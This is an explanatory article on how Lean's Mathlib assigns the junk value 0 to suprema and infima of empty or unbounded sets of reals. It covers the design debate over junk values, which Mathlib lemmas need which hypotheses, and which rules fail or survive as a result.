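# Suprema and infima of empty or unbounded sets of reals in Lean's Mathlib

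## Why Lean gives every set of reals a supremum

Lean is a proof assistant. It combines a formal language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs with a program that checks each proof down to the axioms. Its main mathematical library, Mathlib, includes the functions `sSup` and `sInf`, which return the supremum and the infimum of a set. On the real numbers they return a value for every set, even when the supremum or infimum doesn't exist in ordinary mathematics. In those cases they return 0, so a statement that uses them may not mean what it appears to mean.

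A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof, with the sign `:=` between them:

```lean
theorem two_le_sup (s : Set ℝ) (hb : BddAbove s) (h : (2 : ℝ) ∈ s) : 2 ≤ sSup s := by
  exact le_csSup hb h
```

The first line introduces a set `s` of reals, assumes that `s` has an upper bound (`hb`) and contains 2 (`h`), and concludes that 2 is at most the supremum of `s`. The second line proves this by citing a lemma from Mathlib. Lean's checker certifies that the second line proves the first, but no checker can determine whether the first line expresses what its author meant. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, describe a Lean library with code written by AI agents, and in their experience the risks lay in the statements, not the proofs.

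### Sets without a supremum

An upper bound of a set S of real numbers is a number at least as large as every element of S. The supremum of S is the least upper bound, if there is one. A lower bound is a number no larger than any element of S, and the infimum is the greatest lower bound, if there is one.

The numbers 1 − 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3, … form the set 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and so on. The upper bounds of this set are exactly the numbers from 1 upwards. For example, 0.99 is not an upper bound, because n = 101 gives about 0.9901. The supremum is therefore 1, although 1 is not in the set. The infimum is 0, which is in the set.

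The real numbers are complete, which means that every nonempty set with an upper bound has a supremum, or least upper bound. Sets that are unbounded above and the empty set do not have one. A set that is unbounded above, such as the natural numbers, has no upper bound, so it cannot have a least one. Every real number is an upper bound of the empty set, because the empty set has no elements, and since there is no smallest real number, the empty set has no least upper bound.

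Textbooks often handle both cases by adding two points to the real line, −∞ below everything and +∞ above everything. The only upper bound of the natural numbers is then +∞, so that is their supremum. Every point of the extended line is an upper bound of the empty set, and the least point is −∞, so sup ∅ = −∞. By the same reasoning, inf ∅ = +∞. The empty set is the only set whose infimum exceeds its supremum. This convention preserves the useful rule that if A is contained in B, then sup A ≤ sup B. Since the empty set is contained in every set, its supremum can't be greater than any other set's.

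The empty set is easy to forget. In the 2023 thread *supremum is real or infinite* on the Lean Zulip, the chat forum for Lean users, Nakade asked how to express that a supremum is either a real number or infinite. Mario Carneiro, a longtime contributor, mentioned the reals with a single top element added, then remarked that both infinities can occur if the empty set is allowed.

### Two ways to write the function

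Functions in Lean are total, so they return a value of the output type for every value of the input type and are never undefined. A supremum function of type `Set ℝ → ℝ` must therefore return a real number even for the empty set and the set of natural numbers. It cannot return −∞ or +∞, because neither is a real number.

Someone who wants a supremum with real values can narrow the inputs or invent outputs. Here are the two types side by side, the name `supOf` being made up for the comparison:

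```lean
supOf : (s : Set ℝ) → s.Nonempty → BddAbove s → ℝ
sSup  : Set ℝ → ℝ
```

`supOf` takes three arguments: a set, a proof that the set has an element, and a proof that it has an upper bound. The supremum of the natural numbers therefore can't be written with `supOf`, because the natural numbers have no upper bound. Agda, another proof assistant, treats division similarly. According to Mulligan (2015), *Adventures in Formalization 4*, its division function takes a proof that the denominator is nonzero, which Agda tries to find by itself. Earlier versions of Lean did much the same, according to Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025), *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean*.

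Mathlib's `sSup` takes only the set. It returns the supremum if there is one and a junk value otherwise. Lean users call a function's output a junk value when the mathematical function is undefined on that input. A function can instead return values in a larger type that contains ±∞, and Mathlib has such types. Newcomers tend to expect a function like `supOf`, which would also require proof that the supremum exists. In McNeill's thread *How to declare a supremum* (2025), a learner proved that his set was nonempty and bounded, wrote `sSup A`, got an error, and concluded that his proofs were inadequate. `sSup A` needs neither proof, and the error came from a missing import.

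`supOf` causes trouble when its user rewrites an expression, that is, replaces part of it with something equal. Let A be the set of x with x² ≤ 4 and B the interval from −2 to 2. Suppose the goal is `supOf A hne hb = 2`, where `hne` and `hb` are the proofs that A is nonempty and bounded above, and A = B has already been proved. On paper, one could replace A with B and be nearly done. In Lean, the replacement gives `supOf B hne hb`, where `hne` and `hb` are still proofs about A. Lean doesn't automatically use the theorem that A = B when it checks whether an argument has the right type, so the basic rewriting command, `rw`, fails with the error that the "motive" is not type correct. The motive is the expression with a blank in place of A.

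Manthe (2025), in *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean*, gives the fullest comparison of the two designs and explains that `simp`, Lean's simplification command, can get round this problem by converting the attached proofs as it goes. But when functions that take proofs are nested, Lean may repeatedly copy proofs into other proofs, and the running time can rise exponentially with the number of hypotheses requiring proofs. Manthe wrote a small program to prevent this. In Voss's thread *Opaque junk values for partial functions* (2023), Eric Wieser also pointed out that one often needs two versions of every lemma, depending on which side of the equation the proofs come from.

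Mathlib's users defend junk values mostly for their convenience, the kind that decides whether a large library gets written. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled in Hoek's thread *supremum* (2019) that he had once written a square root function that required a proof that its input was nonnegative. It worked, but he got tired of having to prove facts such as 37 being nonnegative. He gave this as the reason Mathlib gives every set of reals a supremum. In *Implementing supremum from proof that a lub exists* (2023), Fisher tried to build a version of `supOf` while working through an analysis textbook, and Buzzard again recommended the junk-value version as "much easier to use".

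In Boldt's thread *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions* (2025), Jireh Loreaux suggested that doubters try writing 1 / (2/3 + 4/5) with the division that requires an invertible denominator. Just to write the expression, they would need separate proofs that 3, 5 and 22/15 are nonzero.

Oliver Nash made the point more generally in Srinivas's thread *junk values* (2023). A junk value lets one write the expression now and prove later that the input was good, whereas a function that takes proofs requires them immediately. In Voss's thread, Sébastien Gouëzel added that a well-chosen junk value leaves fewer hypotheses to check. The standard example is (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c. Mathlib defines x/0 as 0, so when c = 0 the equation becomes 0 = 0 + 0, and nobody who uses it has to show that c is nonzero. Buzzard advised in Srinivas's thread never to rely on the specific junk value, so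 even people who like the design don't all use it in quite the same way.

Voss proposed that Lean hide the value so that nobody could prove anything silly about it. Gabriel Ebner replied that a hidden value of a/b would still be a real number, so (a/b)² + 1 > 0 would be provable for every b, including 0. If all functions shared one hidden value, there would also be new coincidences between them.

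Not everyone agrees with this choice. Reid Barton argued in the same thread that one nearly always needs to know the facts that make an expression meaningful, since otherwise one could just as well write 37. He concluded that one may as well attach those facts to the expression, where later automation can find them. Manthe's project partly supports Barton. It proves a theorem about infinite two-player games in about 5,000 lines, and its strategies require a proof that it is the player's turn. When Manthe rewrote a position, that proof carried over. With junk values, he would often have had to work out again whose turn it was. He concludes that Mathlib's choice is unnecessary and may even be a disadvantage.

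It is hard to judge how much weight the majority's experience deserves. Nash himself called the superiority of junk values an empirical observation, and the people who observed it are largely those who built Mathlib on junk values. Lean's commands developed around that library. Some of the difficulty Manthe had surely comes from the tools, and he expects better support for proof arguments to remove it. For someone working with Mathlib as it stands, though, the choice to use junk values has already been made.

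### Junk values in proofs and in statements

Many fake proofs that 1 = 0 hide a division by zero. Axel Boldt, who had just finished a Lean textbook, opened his thread with the worry that such a step could go unnoticed in a long proof, since Lean allows the division.

Lean can't give every set of reals a least upper bound, because assuming that the natural numbers have one leads to a contradiction. Suppose M is their least upper bound. For every natural number n, n + 1 is also a natural number, so n + 1 ≤ M and therefore n ≤ M − 1. Then M − 1 is also an upper bound, so M ≤ M − 1, which implies 1 ≤ 0.

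In Lean, M is defined and equals the real number 0, but the next sentence of the argument fails. Proving n ≤ M requires the lemma from the theorem at the start of this section, which takes a proof `hb` that the set is bounded above. No such proof exists for the natural numbers. The claim can't be proved another way either, because M = 0 makes it false for n = 1. In general, a junk value is an ordinary number with ordinary properties, and the lemmas that connect it with the mathematical notion have as hypotheses the conditions under which the connection holds. As Bhavik Mehta told Boldt, Lean won't accept an incorrect proof, but it may accept a correct proof of a dubious statement.

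Let N be the set of natural numbers inside the reals. In Lean, `sSup N ≤ 5` is a theorem, because N is unbounded and `sSup N` therefore takes the junk value 0. A reader will take the theorem for the false claim that no natural number exceeds 5. The proof is correct, but the statement is misleading, because `sSup N` can be written without using any lemma that requires N to be bounded.

Meiburg and colleagues illustrate the difference with two theorems. One is Fermat's Last Theorem, that xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ for positive whole numbers x, y, z and every whole number n > 2. Its statement uses addition, powers and inequality, none of which has a junk value here. A proof can use operations that do have junk values, such as division and integration, without changing what has been proved. The Lean proof they discussed in 2025 was hypothetical, but one now exists. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that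 its model Claude had produced it in 11 days. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform for it, puts it at 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. To rule out junk values, readers need to check only the statement, which Clason and colleagues note unfolds to four lines of definitions.

Their other theorem, the one they formalized, is the generalized quantum Stein's lemma. It concerns how reliably a measurement can tell many copies of a quantum state ρ from a set of alternative states. Its statement uses the relative entropy D(ρ‖σ), which is never negative and measures how distinguishable ρ is from σ. For some pairs of states, D is infinite. The usual Mathlib convention would be to make D real-valued and have it return 0 for those pairs, the same value as for two identical states. But the theorem takes the least D over all the alternatives,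 so a single alternative for which D is infinite would make the minimum 0 and change what the theorem states. Meiburg and colleagues therefore let D take the value +∞, although this made the proofs harder.

A statement can depend on a supremum without mentioning one. Clason and colleagues wanted a lemma about subspaces U and V of a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles that may have infinitely many dimensions. The lemma was that if U has finite dimension and dim U < dim V, then V contains a nonzero vector perpendicular to all of U. The first formal version used Mathlib's `finrank` for the dimension. Mathlib defines `finrank` as the supremum of the sizes of linearly independent sets when that supremum is finite, and as 0 when it is infinite. If U is a line and V is infinite-dimensional, the hypothesis 1 < ∞ therefore becomes 1 < 0, which is false, so the lemma no longer covers this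 case. The formal lemma was still true, but it was weaker than intended. The group's automatic tests for contradictory hypotheses would have passed it, because its hypotheses can still hold when V is finite-dimensional. Clason and colleagues fixed the lemma by using a dimension that can be an infinite cardinal.

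## How Mathlib defines the real supremum, and which rules survive

Mathlib uses `sSup` for many ordered types, including the natural numbers, the integers and the reals, and proves most facts about suprema once for all of them. The value 0 for sets without a supremum comes from the definition for the reals, so the general lemmas can't depend on it and have hypotheses that exclude such sets. Anyone who drops one of these hypotheses for the reals has to check whether the result still holds with the value 0.

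### The general rules and their conditions

A class in Lean is a list of operations and facts that a type may come with, and an instance supplies them for one particular type. Mathlib describes orders like the reals with the class `ConditionallyCompleteLattice`. A type in this class has an order in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. It also has functions `sSup` and `sInf` that satisfy four rules:

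```lean
le_csSup : ∀ s a, BddAbove s → a ∈ s → a ≤ sSup s
csSup_le : ∀ s a, Set.Nonempty s → a ∈ upperBounds s → sSup s ≤ a
csInf_le : ∀ s a, BddBelow s → a ∈ s → sInf s ≤ a
le_csInf : ∀ s a, Set.Nonempty s → a ∈ lowerBounds s → a ≤ sInf s
```

The arrows mean "implies". By `le_csSup`, if s has an upper bound and a is an element of s, then a is at most the supremum, so the supremum is an upper bound. By `csSup_le`, if s is nonempty and a is an upper bound of s, then the supremum is at most a, so no upper bound is smaller than the supremum. `csInf_le` and `le_csInf` are the corresponding rules for the infimum, with lower bounds in place of upper bounds and the inequalities reversed.

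`le_csSup` doesn't need a hypothesis that s is nonempty, because a ∈ s implies it. `csSup_le` doesn't need `BddAbove`, because a is an upper bound of s. Both rules therefore apply only to sets that are nonempty and bounded above. On all other sets, the four rules don't constrain `sSup`, so it could return any real number, even a different one for each set.

On the reals, `le_csSup` needs `BddAbove` and `csSup_le` needs `Nonempty`, whatever junk values are chosen. The natural numbers have no real upper bound and there is no smallest real number, but without these conditions `le_csSup` would imply that the first exists, and `csSup_le` would imply that the supremum of ∅ is the second.

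In a complete lattice, every set has a supremum and an infimum, so the lemmas don't need these conditions. Mathlib adds a c, for "conditionally", to the names of the lemmas that do need them. For example, `sInf_le` is the rule for complete lattices, and `csInf_le` is the same rule with the hypothesis that the set is bounded below. Applying `sInf_le` to a set of reals gives an error because Lean can't find a complete lattice structure on ℝ.

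Some consequences of the rules need fewer conditions than one might expect. If s is a nonempty set of reals and b < sSup s, then some element of s is larger than b. Otherwise b would be an upper bound, and `csSup_le` would give sSup s ≤ b. This argument doesn't require s to be bounded above, and neither does Mathlib's lemma `exists_lt_of_lt_csSup`. The converse does require it. The natural numbers contain 1, which is larger than 0.5, but `sSup ℕ` is 0, so 0.5 < `sSup ℕ` is false. (Here and below, ℕ inside `sSup` means the natural numbers as a set of reals.) In a complete linear order, the two directions form a single "if and only if". For the reals, Mathlib also has them as two lemmas with different hypotheses.

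### One value for all unbounded sets

Any two real numbers are comparable, so the reals also belong to a narrower class, `ConditionallyCompleteLinearOrder`. It has some technical fields about deciding comparisons, and two about junk values:

```lean
csSup_of_not_bddAbove : ∀ s, ¬BddAbove s → sSup s = sSup ∅
csInf_of_not_bddBelow : ∀ s, ¬BddBelow s → sInf s = sInf ∅
```

Every set without an upper bound has the same supremum as the empty set, and every set without a lower bound has the same infimum as the empty set. The class doesn't specify these values or require `sSup ∅` and `sInf ∅` to be equal.

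Mathlib's general definition could not fix 0 as the value, since some of the orders it covers have no 0. One example is the open interval from 1 to 2, treated as an order of its own. The numbers 2 − 1/n for n = 2, 3, 4, … have no upper bound inside this interval, because they get arbitrarily close to 2, which lies outside it. Mathlib must still assign them a supremum inside the interval. For such subsets it uses the type's default element, which is designated in advance, as its source code on LeanSearch, a search engine for Mathlib, shows. The natural numbers belong to a further class of orders that have a least element, and in these orders the supremum of ∅ is that element.

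The convention for unbounded sets is newer than the four rules. Mathlib's *Theory of conditionally complete lattices*, part of the documentation for the previous version of the language, Lean 3, lists the four rules for linear orders but no rule about unbounded sets. Its header marks the file as synchronized with the Lean 4 library, so Mathlib seems to have added the convention after moving the file to Lean 4. The comment on the new field calls it a convention and gives no reason. Mathlib probably added it because it makes some lemmas true for all sets.

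One such lemma, `csSup_eq_csSup_of_forall_exists_le`, compares two sets s and t. If every element of s is at most some element of t, and every element of t is at most some element of s, then `sSup s = sSup t`. The natural numbers and the even natural numbers meet this condition, since each n is at most 2n and each even number is at most itself. Both sets are unbounded, so the convention gives both the supremum of ∅. Under the four rules alone, an order could give them different suprema, such as 0 and 7, and the lemma would be false. With the convention, the lemma holds "even when the sets may be empty or unbounded", according to its note in Mathlib.

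### The definition on the reals

For a set s of real numbers, Mathlib defines `sSup s` by cases. If s is nonempty and bounded above, the theorem `exists_isLUB` proves that s has a least upper bound, and the function `Classical.choose` returns that bound, which is unique. If s is empty or unbounded above, `sSup s` is 0. The theorem `Real.sSup_def` states this definition as an equation, so users can replace `sSup s` with the two cases in a proof.

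Mathlib proves `exists_isLUB`, the completeness of the real numbers, from the construction of the reals as limits of sequences of fractions. For each positive whole number n, the proof takes the largest integer m such that m/n is at most some element of s. If s is the set of x with x² ≤ 2, then n = 10 gives 14/10, n = 100 gives 141/100, and n = 1000 gives 1414/1000. These fractions get closer together as n grows, so they determine a real number, here √2. The proof then shows that this number is an upper bound of s and that no smaller number is. The set s must be nonempty and bounded above for a largest m to exist, because no integer qualifies if s is empty and every integer qualifies if s is unbounded above.

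Lean can't compute `sSup s` by running this definition, because no procedure decides for an arbitrary set of reals whether it has an upper bound. Users instead prove facts about its value, with `isLUB_sSup` when the set is nonempty and bounded above, `sSup_empty` when it is empty, and `sSup_of_not_bddAbove` when it has no upper bound.

Mathlib defines the infimum `sInf s` as `-sSup (-s)`, where −s is the set of all −x with x in s, so the infimum needs no separate case distinction. For example, if s is [1, ∞), then −s is (−∞, −1], whose supremum is −1, so the infimum of s is 1. If s is empty or unbounded below, then −s is empty or unbounded above, so its supremum is 0 and the infimum of s is −0, which is also 0. If Mathlib had chosen a different junk value c for the supremum, the junk value of the infimum would be −c.

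The last two columns of the following table give the textbook values on the line with −∞ and +∞ added.

| s | `sSup s` | `sInf s` | Textbook supremum | Textbook infimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | −∞ | +∞ |
| [−5, −3] | −3 | −5 | −3 | −5 |
| [1, ∞) | 0 | 1 | +∞ | 1 |
| (−∞, −1] | −1 | 0 | −1 | −∞ |
| ℝ | 0 | 0 | +∞ | −∞ |

In Mathlib, the set [1, ∞) has infimum 1 and supremum 0, so its supremum is smaller than its infimum and smaller than every element. The order is also reversed for (−∞, −1], which has infimum 0 and supremum −1. In textbooks, only the empty set has an infimum above its supremum, but in Mathlib both of its values are 0. The lemma `Real.sInf_le_sSup` therefore applies to any set s that is bounded below and above, including the empty set. The general lemma, `csInf_le_csSup`, also needs s to be nonempty.

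For the same reason, a set doesn't always lie between its infimum and its supremum. If `s` is [1, ∞), then `sInf s` is 1 and `sSup s` is 0, so the interval from `sInf s` to `sSup s` is empty. If `s` is ℝ, both values are 0, so the interval contains only 0.

### What a bound on the supremum means

Suppose a theorem in Lean concludes that `sSup s ≤ a`, for a set s of reals and a real number a. If s is nonempty and bounded above, `sSup s` is the least upper bound. Every element of s is then at most `sSup s`, so `sSup s ≤ a` makes a an upper bound too. Conversely, if a is an upper bound, then `sSup s ≤ a`, because the supremum is the least one. If s is empty or unbounded above, `sSup s` is 0 and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ a. Altogether, `sSup s ≤ a` is true in exactly two cases:

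- s is nonempty and bounded above, and a is an upper bound of s;
- s is empty or unbounded above, and 0 ≤ a.

The inequality `sSup s ≤ 5` holds for [−5, −3], but also for ∅, [1, ∞) and ℝ, because Mathlib sets `sSup s` to 0 when s is empty or unbounded above. Since 0 > −1, the inequality `sSup s ≤ -1` fails for all such sets, so it implies that s has an element and that no element exceeds −1. It fails for ∅ even though −1 is an upper bound of ∅.

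The sign of a matters in the same way for lower bounds on the supremum. On paper, a ≤ sup s means that no upper bound of s is smaller than a. In Lean the meaning depends on a:

| Statement | Sign of a | Meaning in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| `sSup s ≤ a` | a ≥ 0 | a is an upper bound of s, or s is unbounded above |
| `sSup s ≤ a` | a < 0 | a is an upper bound of s, and s is nonempty |
| `a ≤ sSup s` | a ≤ 0 | no upper bound of s is smaller than a, or s is empty |
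| `a ≤ sSup s` | a > 0 | no upper bound of s is smaller than a, and s is bounded above |

The last row contains true textbook statements that can be disproved in Lean. For example, the supremum of [1, ∞) is +∞, which is at least 2, but `2 ≤ sSup s` is false for this set because `sSup s` is 0. The first row contains a false textbook statement that can be proved in Lean.

You can tell whether a claim about `sSup s` rules out the junk case by replacing `sSup s` with 0. The claim `sSup s = 5` becomes 0 = 5, which is false, so it can hold only if `s` has a supremum. The claims `sSup s = 0` and `sSup s ≤ 5` become 0 = 0 and 0 ≤ 5, which are true, so they hold for every set that is empty or unbounded above. Similarly, the claim that `sSup s` is positive rules out the junk case, but the claim that it is nonnegative doesn't.

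In Lean, the argument for `sSup s = 5` looks like this:

```lean
theorem isLUB_five {s : Set ℝ} (h : sSup s = 5) : IsLUB s 5 := by
  have hne : s.Nonempty := by
    by_contra hs
    rw [Set.not_nonempty_iff_eq_empty.mp hs, Real.sSup_empty] at h
    norm_num at h
  have hb : BddAbove s := by
    by_contra hs
    rw [Real.sSup_of_not_bddAbove hs] at h
    norm_num at h
  rw [← h]
  exact Real.isLUB_sSup hne hb
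```

The conclusion `IsLUB s 5` means that 5 is the least upper bound of s. If s were empty or unbounded above, `h` would become 0 = 5, which the arithmetic command `norm_num` shows to be false. So s is nonempty and bounded above, and `Real.isLUB_sSup` applies. The same proof works for every number except 0. For 0 the theorem is false, because `sSup ∅ = 0` and 0 isn't the least upper bound of ∅.

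Snir Broshi raised a similar point about general orders in a January thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026). The thread concerned a lemma about the supremum of finitely many values and the greatest element ⊤ of an order. Violeta Hernández observed that any other value could replace ⊤, except perhaps when the supremum is taken over no values. Broshi answered that replacing ⊤ with another value y requires the hypothesis that the supremum of the empty set is not y. On the reals, that hypothesis is y ≠ 0.

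When a theorem assumes a claim about `sSup s`, the same test shows which sets the theorem covers. If the assumption is false at 0, the theorem excludes every set without a supremum. This was the error in the lemma of Clason and colleagues, where 1 < ∞ became 1 < 0. If the assumption is true at 0, the theorem covers all those sets and may be false as a result. For example, "If `sSup s ≤ 5`, then every element of s is at most 5" is false in Lean, because ℕ satisfies the hypothesis and contains 6. "If `sSup s ≤ -1`, then every element of s is at most −1" is true without further hypotheses.

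### Lemmas that depend on the 0

Buzzard's advice was never to rely on a specific junk value. Mathlib's own lemmas about the reals do rely on it in places, in order to save their users some hypotheses:

```lean
Real.sSup_le      : (∀ x ∈ s, x ≤ a) → 0 ≤ a → sSup s ≤ a
Real.sSup_nonneg  : (∀ x ∈ s, 0 ≤ x) → 0 ≤ sSup s
Real.sSup_nonneg' : (∃ x ∈ s, 0 ≤ x) → 0 ≤ sSup s
```

`Real.sSup_le` resembles the general rule `csSup_le`, but it assumes 0 ≤ a where `csSup_le` assumes that s is nonempty. If every element of s is at most a, then s is bounded above, so the only junk case left is the empty set, where the conclusion becomes 0 ≤ a. The lemma is convenient when s might be empty and a is never negative, as with a distance or an error bound. Without the sign condition it would be false, because every element of ∅ is vacuously at most −1, but `sSup ∅` is 0.

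`Real.sSup_le` can be mistaken for a rule about complete lattices because its name has no c. The complete-lattice lemma is `sSup_le`, which differs in name only by lacking the prefix `Real.` and needs no sign condition. A person who copies a proof from a complete lattice to the reals and adds the prefix will have a new goal to prove, 0 ≤ a, which may be false.

`Real.sSup_nonneg` shows that the supremum of s is nonnegative if every element of s is, without requiring s to be nonempty or bounded above. If s is nonempty and bounded above, its supremum is at least as large as any of its elements, which are all nonnegative. Otherwise, its supremum is 0. The lemma would be false on the extended line, because every element of ∅ is vacuously nonnegative but the supremum of ∅ is −∞. It therefore holds on the reals partly because of the junk value 0.

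`Real.sSup_nonneg'` assumes only that some element of s is nonnegative. The set {−2, 3} satisfies this even though −2 is negative. The hypothesis rules out the empty set, so Mathlib uses the junk value 0 only if s is unbounded above. On paper the supremum would then be +∞, which is also nonnegative, so the junk value has the right sign.

Mathlib has corresponding lemmas for infima, such as `Real.le_sInf`, where a lower bound a must satisfy a ≤ 0, and `Real.sInf_nonneg`, by which a set without negative elements has a nonnegative infimum. Another choice of junk value would weaken this collection of lemmas. If the junk values were 37 for suprema and −37 for infima, `Real.sSup_le` would need the hypothesis 37 ≤ a, and `Real.sInf_nonneg` would be false for the empty set.

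Inside a proof, these lemmas are harmless and save work. But when the reported result is 0 ≤ `sSup s`, a proof by `Real.sSup_nonneg` is no evidence that s has a supremum.

### Rules that fail

Several rules that hold for sets with a supremum are false in Lean for sets without one. In the table, s + c is the set of all x + c with x in s, and s + t is the set of all x + y with x in s and y in t. The last two columns contain the values of the two sides of each rule.

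| Rule | Counterexample | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| If s ⊆ t, then sup s ≤ sup t | s = ∅, t = [−5, −3] | 0 | −3 |
| If s ⊆ t, then sup s ≤ sup t | s = {1}, t = [1, ∞) | 1 | 0 |
| sup(s + c) = sup s + c | s = ∅, c = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| sup(s + c) = sup s + c | s = [1, ∞), c = 3 | 0 | 3 |
| sup(s + t) = sup s + sup t | s = {2}, t = ∅ | 0 | 2 |
| sup(s + t) = sup s + sup t | s = {2}, t = [1, ∞) | 0 | 2 |
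| sup(s ∪ {a}) = max(a, sup s) | s = ∅, a = −3 | −3 | 0 |
| sup(s ∩ t) ≤ min(sup s, sup t) | s = [−5, −3], t = [−2, −1] | 0 | −3 |

Lean can prove that these rules fail. Here is a short disproof of the first one, using the set {−3} in place of the interval:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ s t : Set ℝ, s ⊆ t → sSup s ≤ sSup t := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h ∅ {-3} (Set.empty_subset _)
  rw [Real.sSup_empty, csSup_singleton] at h1
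  norm_num at h1
```

The proof assumes the rule and applies it to ∅ and {−3}. Lean then replaces the two suprema with their values, which gives the false inequality 0 ≤ −3.

In a complete lattice, s ⊆ t is enough to give sSup s ≤ sSup t (`sSup_le_sSup` on LeanSearch). On the reals, Mathlib's monotonicity lemma `csSup_le_csSup` also requires s to be nonempty and t to be bounded above. Since s ⊆ t, it follows that t is nonempty and s is bounded above, so no further hypotheses are needed. Both hypotheses would still be necessary if Mathlib used a different junk value d. The empty set is contained in {d − 1}, so monotonicity would require d ≤ d − 1, and {d + 1} is contained in the unbounded set [d + 1, ∞), so it would also require d + 1 ≤ d.

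If t has no negative elements, the rule that s ⊆ t implies `sSup s ≤ sSup t` doesn't need s to be nonempty. When s is empty, `sSup s` is 0, and `Real.sSup_nonneg` proves 0 ≤ `sSup t`. The set t must still be bounded above, because {1} is a subset of [1, ∞), but Mathlib gives {1} a supremum of 1 and [1, ∞) a supremum of 0.

The rule sup(s + c) = sup s + c fails for every set s without a real supremum, unless c = 0. If s is empty or unbounded above, so is s + c. The left side is then the junk value d, and the right side is d + c. On the extended real line, the rule holds for these sets because +∞ + c = +∞ and −∞ + c = −∞.

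This failure can be used to resolve an ambiguity. The equation `sSup s = 0` holds when 0 is the least upper bound of s, but also when s is empty or unbounded above. In the last two cases the supremum of s + 1 is also 0, so it equals 1 exactly when 0 is the least upper bound of s. Writing a theorem this way would be odd, though, and `IsLUB s 0` is clearer.

The rule sSup (s + t) = sSup s + sSup t fails exactly when one set has no supremum and the other has a nonzero supremum. If both sets have a supremum, the rule holds. If at least one doesn't, then s + t is empty (when s or t is empty) or unbounded above (otherwise), so the left side is 0. The right side is the supremum of whichever set has one, or 0 if neither does. The rule therefore holds for ℕ and ℕ, where both sides are 0, so a spot check with two unbounded sets wouldn't reveal the failure. An inequality in either direction can also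 fail. With t = ∅, the set s = {2} gives 0 on the left and 2 on the right, and s = {−2} gives 0 and −2.

Mathlib proves `csSup_insert`, the rule that adding an element a to a set s gives a set with supremum max(a, sSup s), only for s nonempty and bounded above. The rule can fail when s is empty because Mathlib sets the supremum of ∅ to 0. Building {−5, −3} from ∅ one element at a time would give max(−5, 0) = 0 and then max(−3, 0) = 0, although the supremum is −3. Starting with a single element avoids the problem. The supremum of {a, b} is the larger of a and b with no conditions, because {a, b} is always nonempty and bounded.

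The rule for intersections is easy to misapply because it can fail even when s and t are both ordinary sets. In the last row of the table, they are disjoint bounded intervals with negative suprema. Mathlib's lemma `csSup_inter_le` therefore requires s ∩ t to be nonempty, in addition to its hypotheses about s and t.

Intervals with variable endpoints behave similarly. The half-open interval [a, b) is the set of reals x with a ≤ x < b. Its supremum is b if a < b, but if a = 7 and b = 4, the interval is empty and its supremum in Lean is 0. The lemma `csSup_Ico` therefore assumes a < b. The set of all reals below b needs no such hypothesis, because it is never empty and its supremum is always b.

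### Rules that survive

Let c·s be the set of all cx with x in s. The rule sup(c·s) = c · sup s still holds for every set s of reals and every c ≥ 0.

The rule sup(c·s) = c · sup s holds for every real c ≥ 0. If c > 0, a number b is an upper bound of s exactly when cb is an upper bound of c·s. So if s has a least upper bound, c times that number is the least upper bound of c·s. If s is empty or unbounded above, c·s is too, so both suprema are 0 and the rule holds because c · 0 = 0. If c = 0, the right side is 0. The left side is also 0, because 0·s is {0} when s has an element and empty otherwise, and both of those sets have supremum 0.

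The argument depends on the junk value being 0. Doubling the empty set leaves it empty, so with a junk value d the rule would require d = 2d, which holds only for d = 0. The rule is less reliable on the extended real line, where it fails when the empty set is scaled by 0. The set 0·∅ is empty, so its supremum is −∞, but 0 · (−∞) is 0 under the usual convention.

Unit conversions show the difference between scaling and translation. In Mathlib, an empty set of reals has the supremum 0, whatever unit the numbers represent. Converting metres to centimetres multiplies by 100, so a supremum of 0 metres correctly becomes 0 centimetres. Converting degrees Celsius to kelvins adds 273.15, so a supremum of 0 °C becomes 273.15 K, although the empty set of temperatures in kelvins still has the supremum 0. A lemma that converts the supremum of a set of temperatures between these units therefore needs the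 hypothesis that the set has a least upper bound, which the corresponding lemma for lengths does not need.

Changing the sign of every element also works without conditions, provided that the supremum and the infimum trade places. Mathlib has the rules as `Real.sSup_neg` and `Real.sInf_neg`:

```lean
Real.sSup_neg (s : Set ℝ) : sSup (-s) = -sInf s
Real.sInf_neg (s : Set ℝ) : sInf (-s) = -sSup s
```

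The rules for negation follow directly from the definition of `sInf s` as `-sSup (-s)`, so they would hold for any junk value. Together with the rule for nonnegative constants, they imply that if c < 0, the supremum of c·s is c times the infimum of s. For example, if s = [1, ∞) and c = −2, the infimum of s is 1, and the supremum of c·s = (−∞, −2] is −2 · 1 = −2.

In ordinary mathematics, the supremum of s ∪ t is the larger of the suprema of s and t. In Lean, it is at most the larger of the two, for all sets s and t of real numbers (`csSup_union_le`). If one set is empty, the union is the other set, so its supremum is one of the two. If one set is unbounded above, so is the union, and both have supremum 0. The supremum of the union can be strictly smaller than the larger of the two suprema. For example, [1, 2] ∪ [3, ∞) is unbounded above and has supremum 0, but [1, 2] has supremum 2.

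## Suprema of functions, and restricted or nested suprema

For a function `f` from an index type `ι` to the reals, Mathlib defines the supremum `iSup f`, usually written `⨆ i, f i`, as `sSup (range f)`, where `range f` is the set of all values of `f`. Similarly, the infimum `iInf f`, or `⨅ i, f i`, is `sInf (range f)`.

The junk values therefore carry over from sets to functions. If ι has no elements, the range is empty and both `iSup f` and `iInf f` are 0 (`Real.iSup_of_isEmpty` and `Real.iInf_of_isEmpty`). `iSup f` is also 0 if f is unbounded above, and `iInf f` is 0 if f is unbounded below. For example, `⨆ x : ℝ, x ^ 2` is 0 because squares have no upper bound. The infimum of x² is also 0 in Lean, which is the correct mathematical value.

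Most lemmas about functions have the same conditions as those about sets, but comparing the suprema of two functions doesn't require a nonemptiness condition. If f(i) ≤ g(i) for every i and g is bounded above, then `iSup f ≤ iSup g` (`ciSup_mono`). This holds even for an empty index type because f and g share that type, so their ranges are either both empty or both nonempty. The bound on g is still necessary. If f(n) = 1 and g(n) = n + 1 for natural n, then f ≤ g everywhere, but `iSup f` is 1 and `iSup g` is 0.

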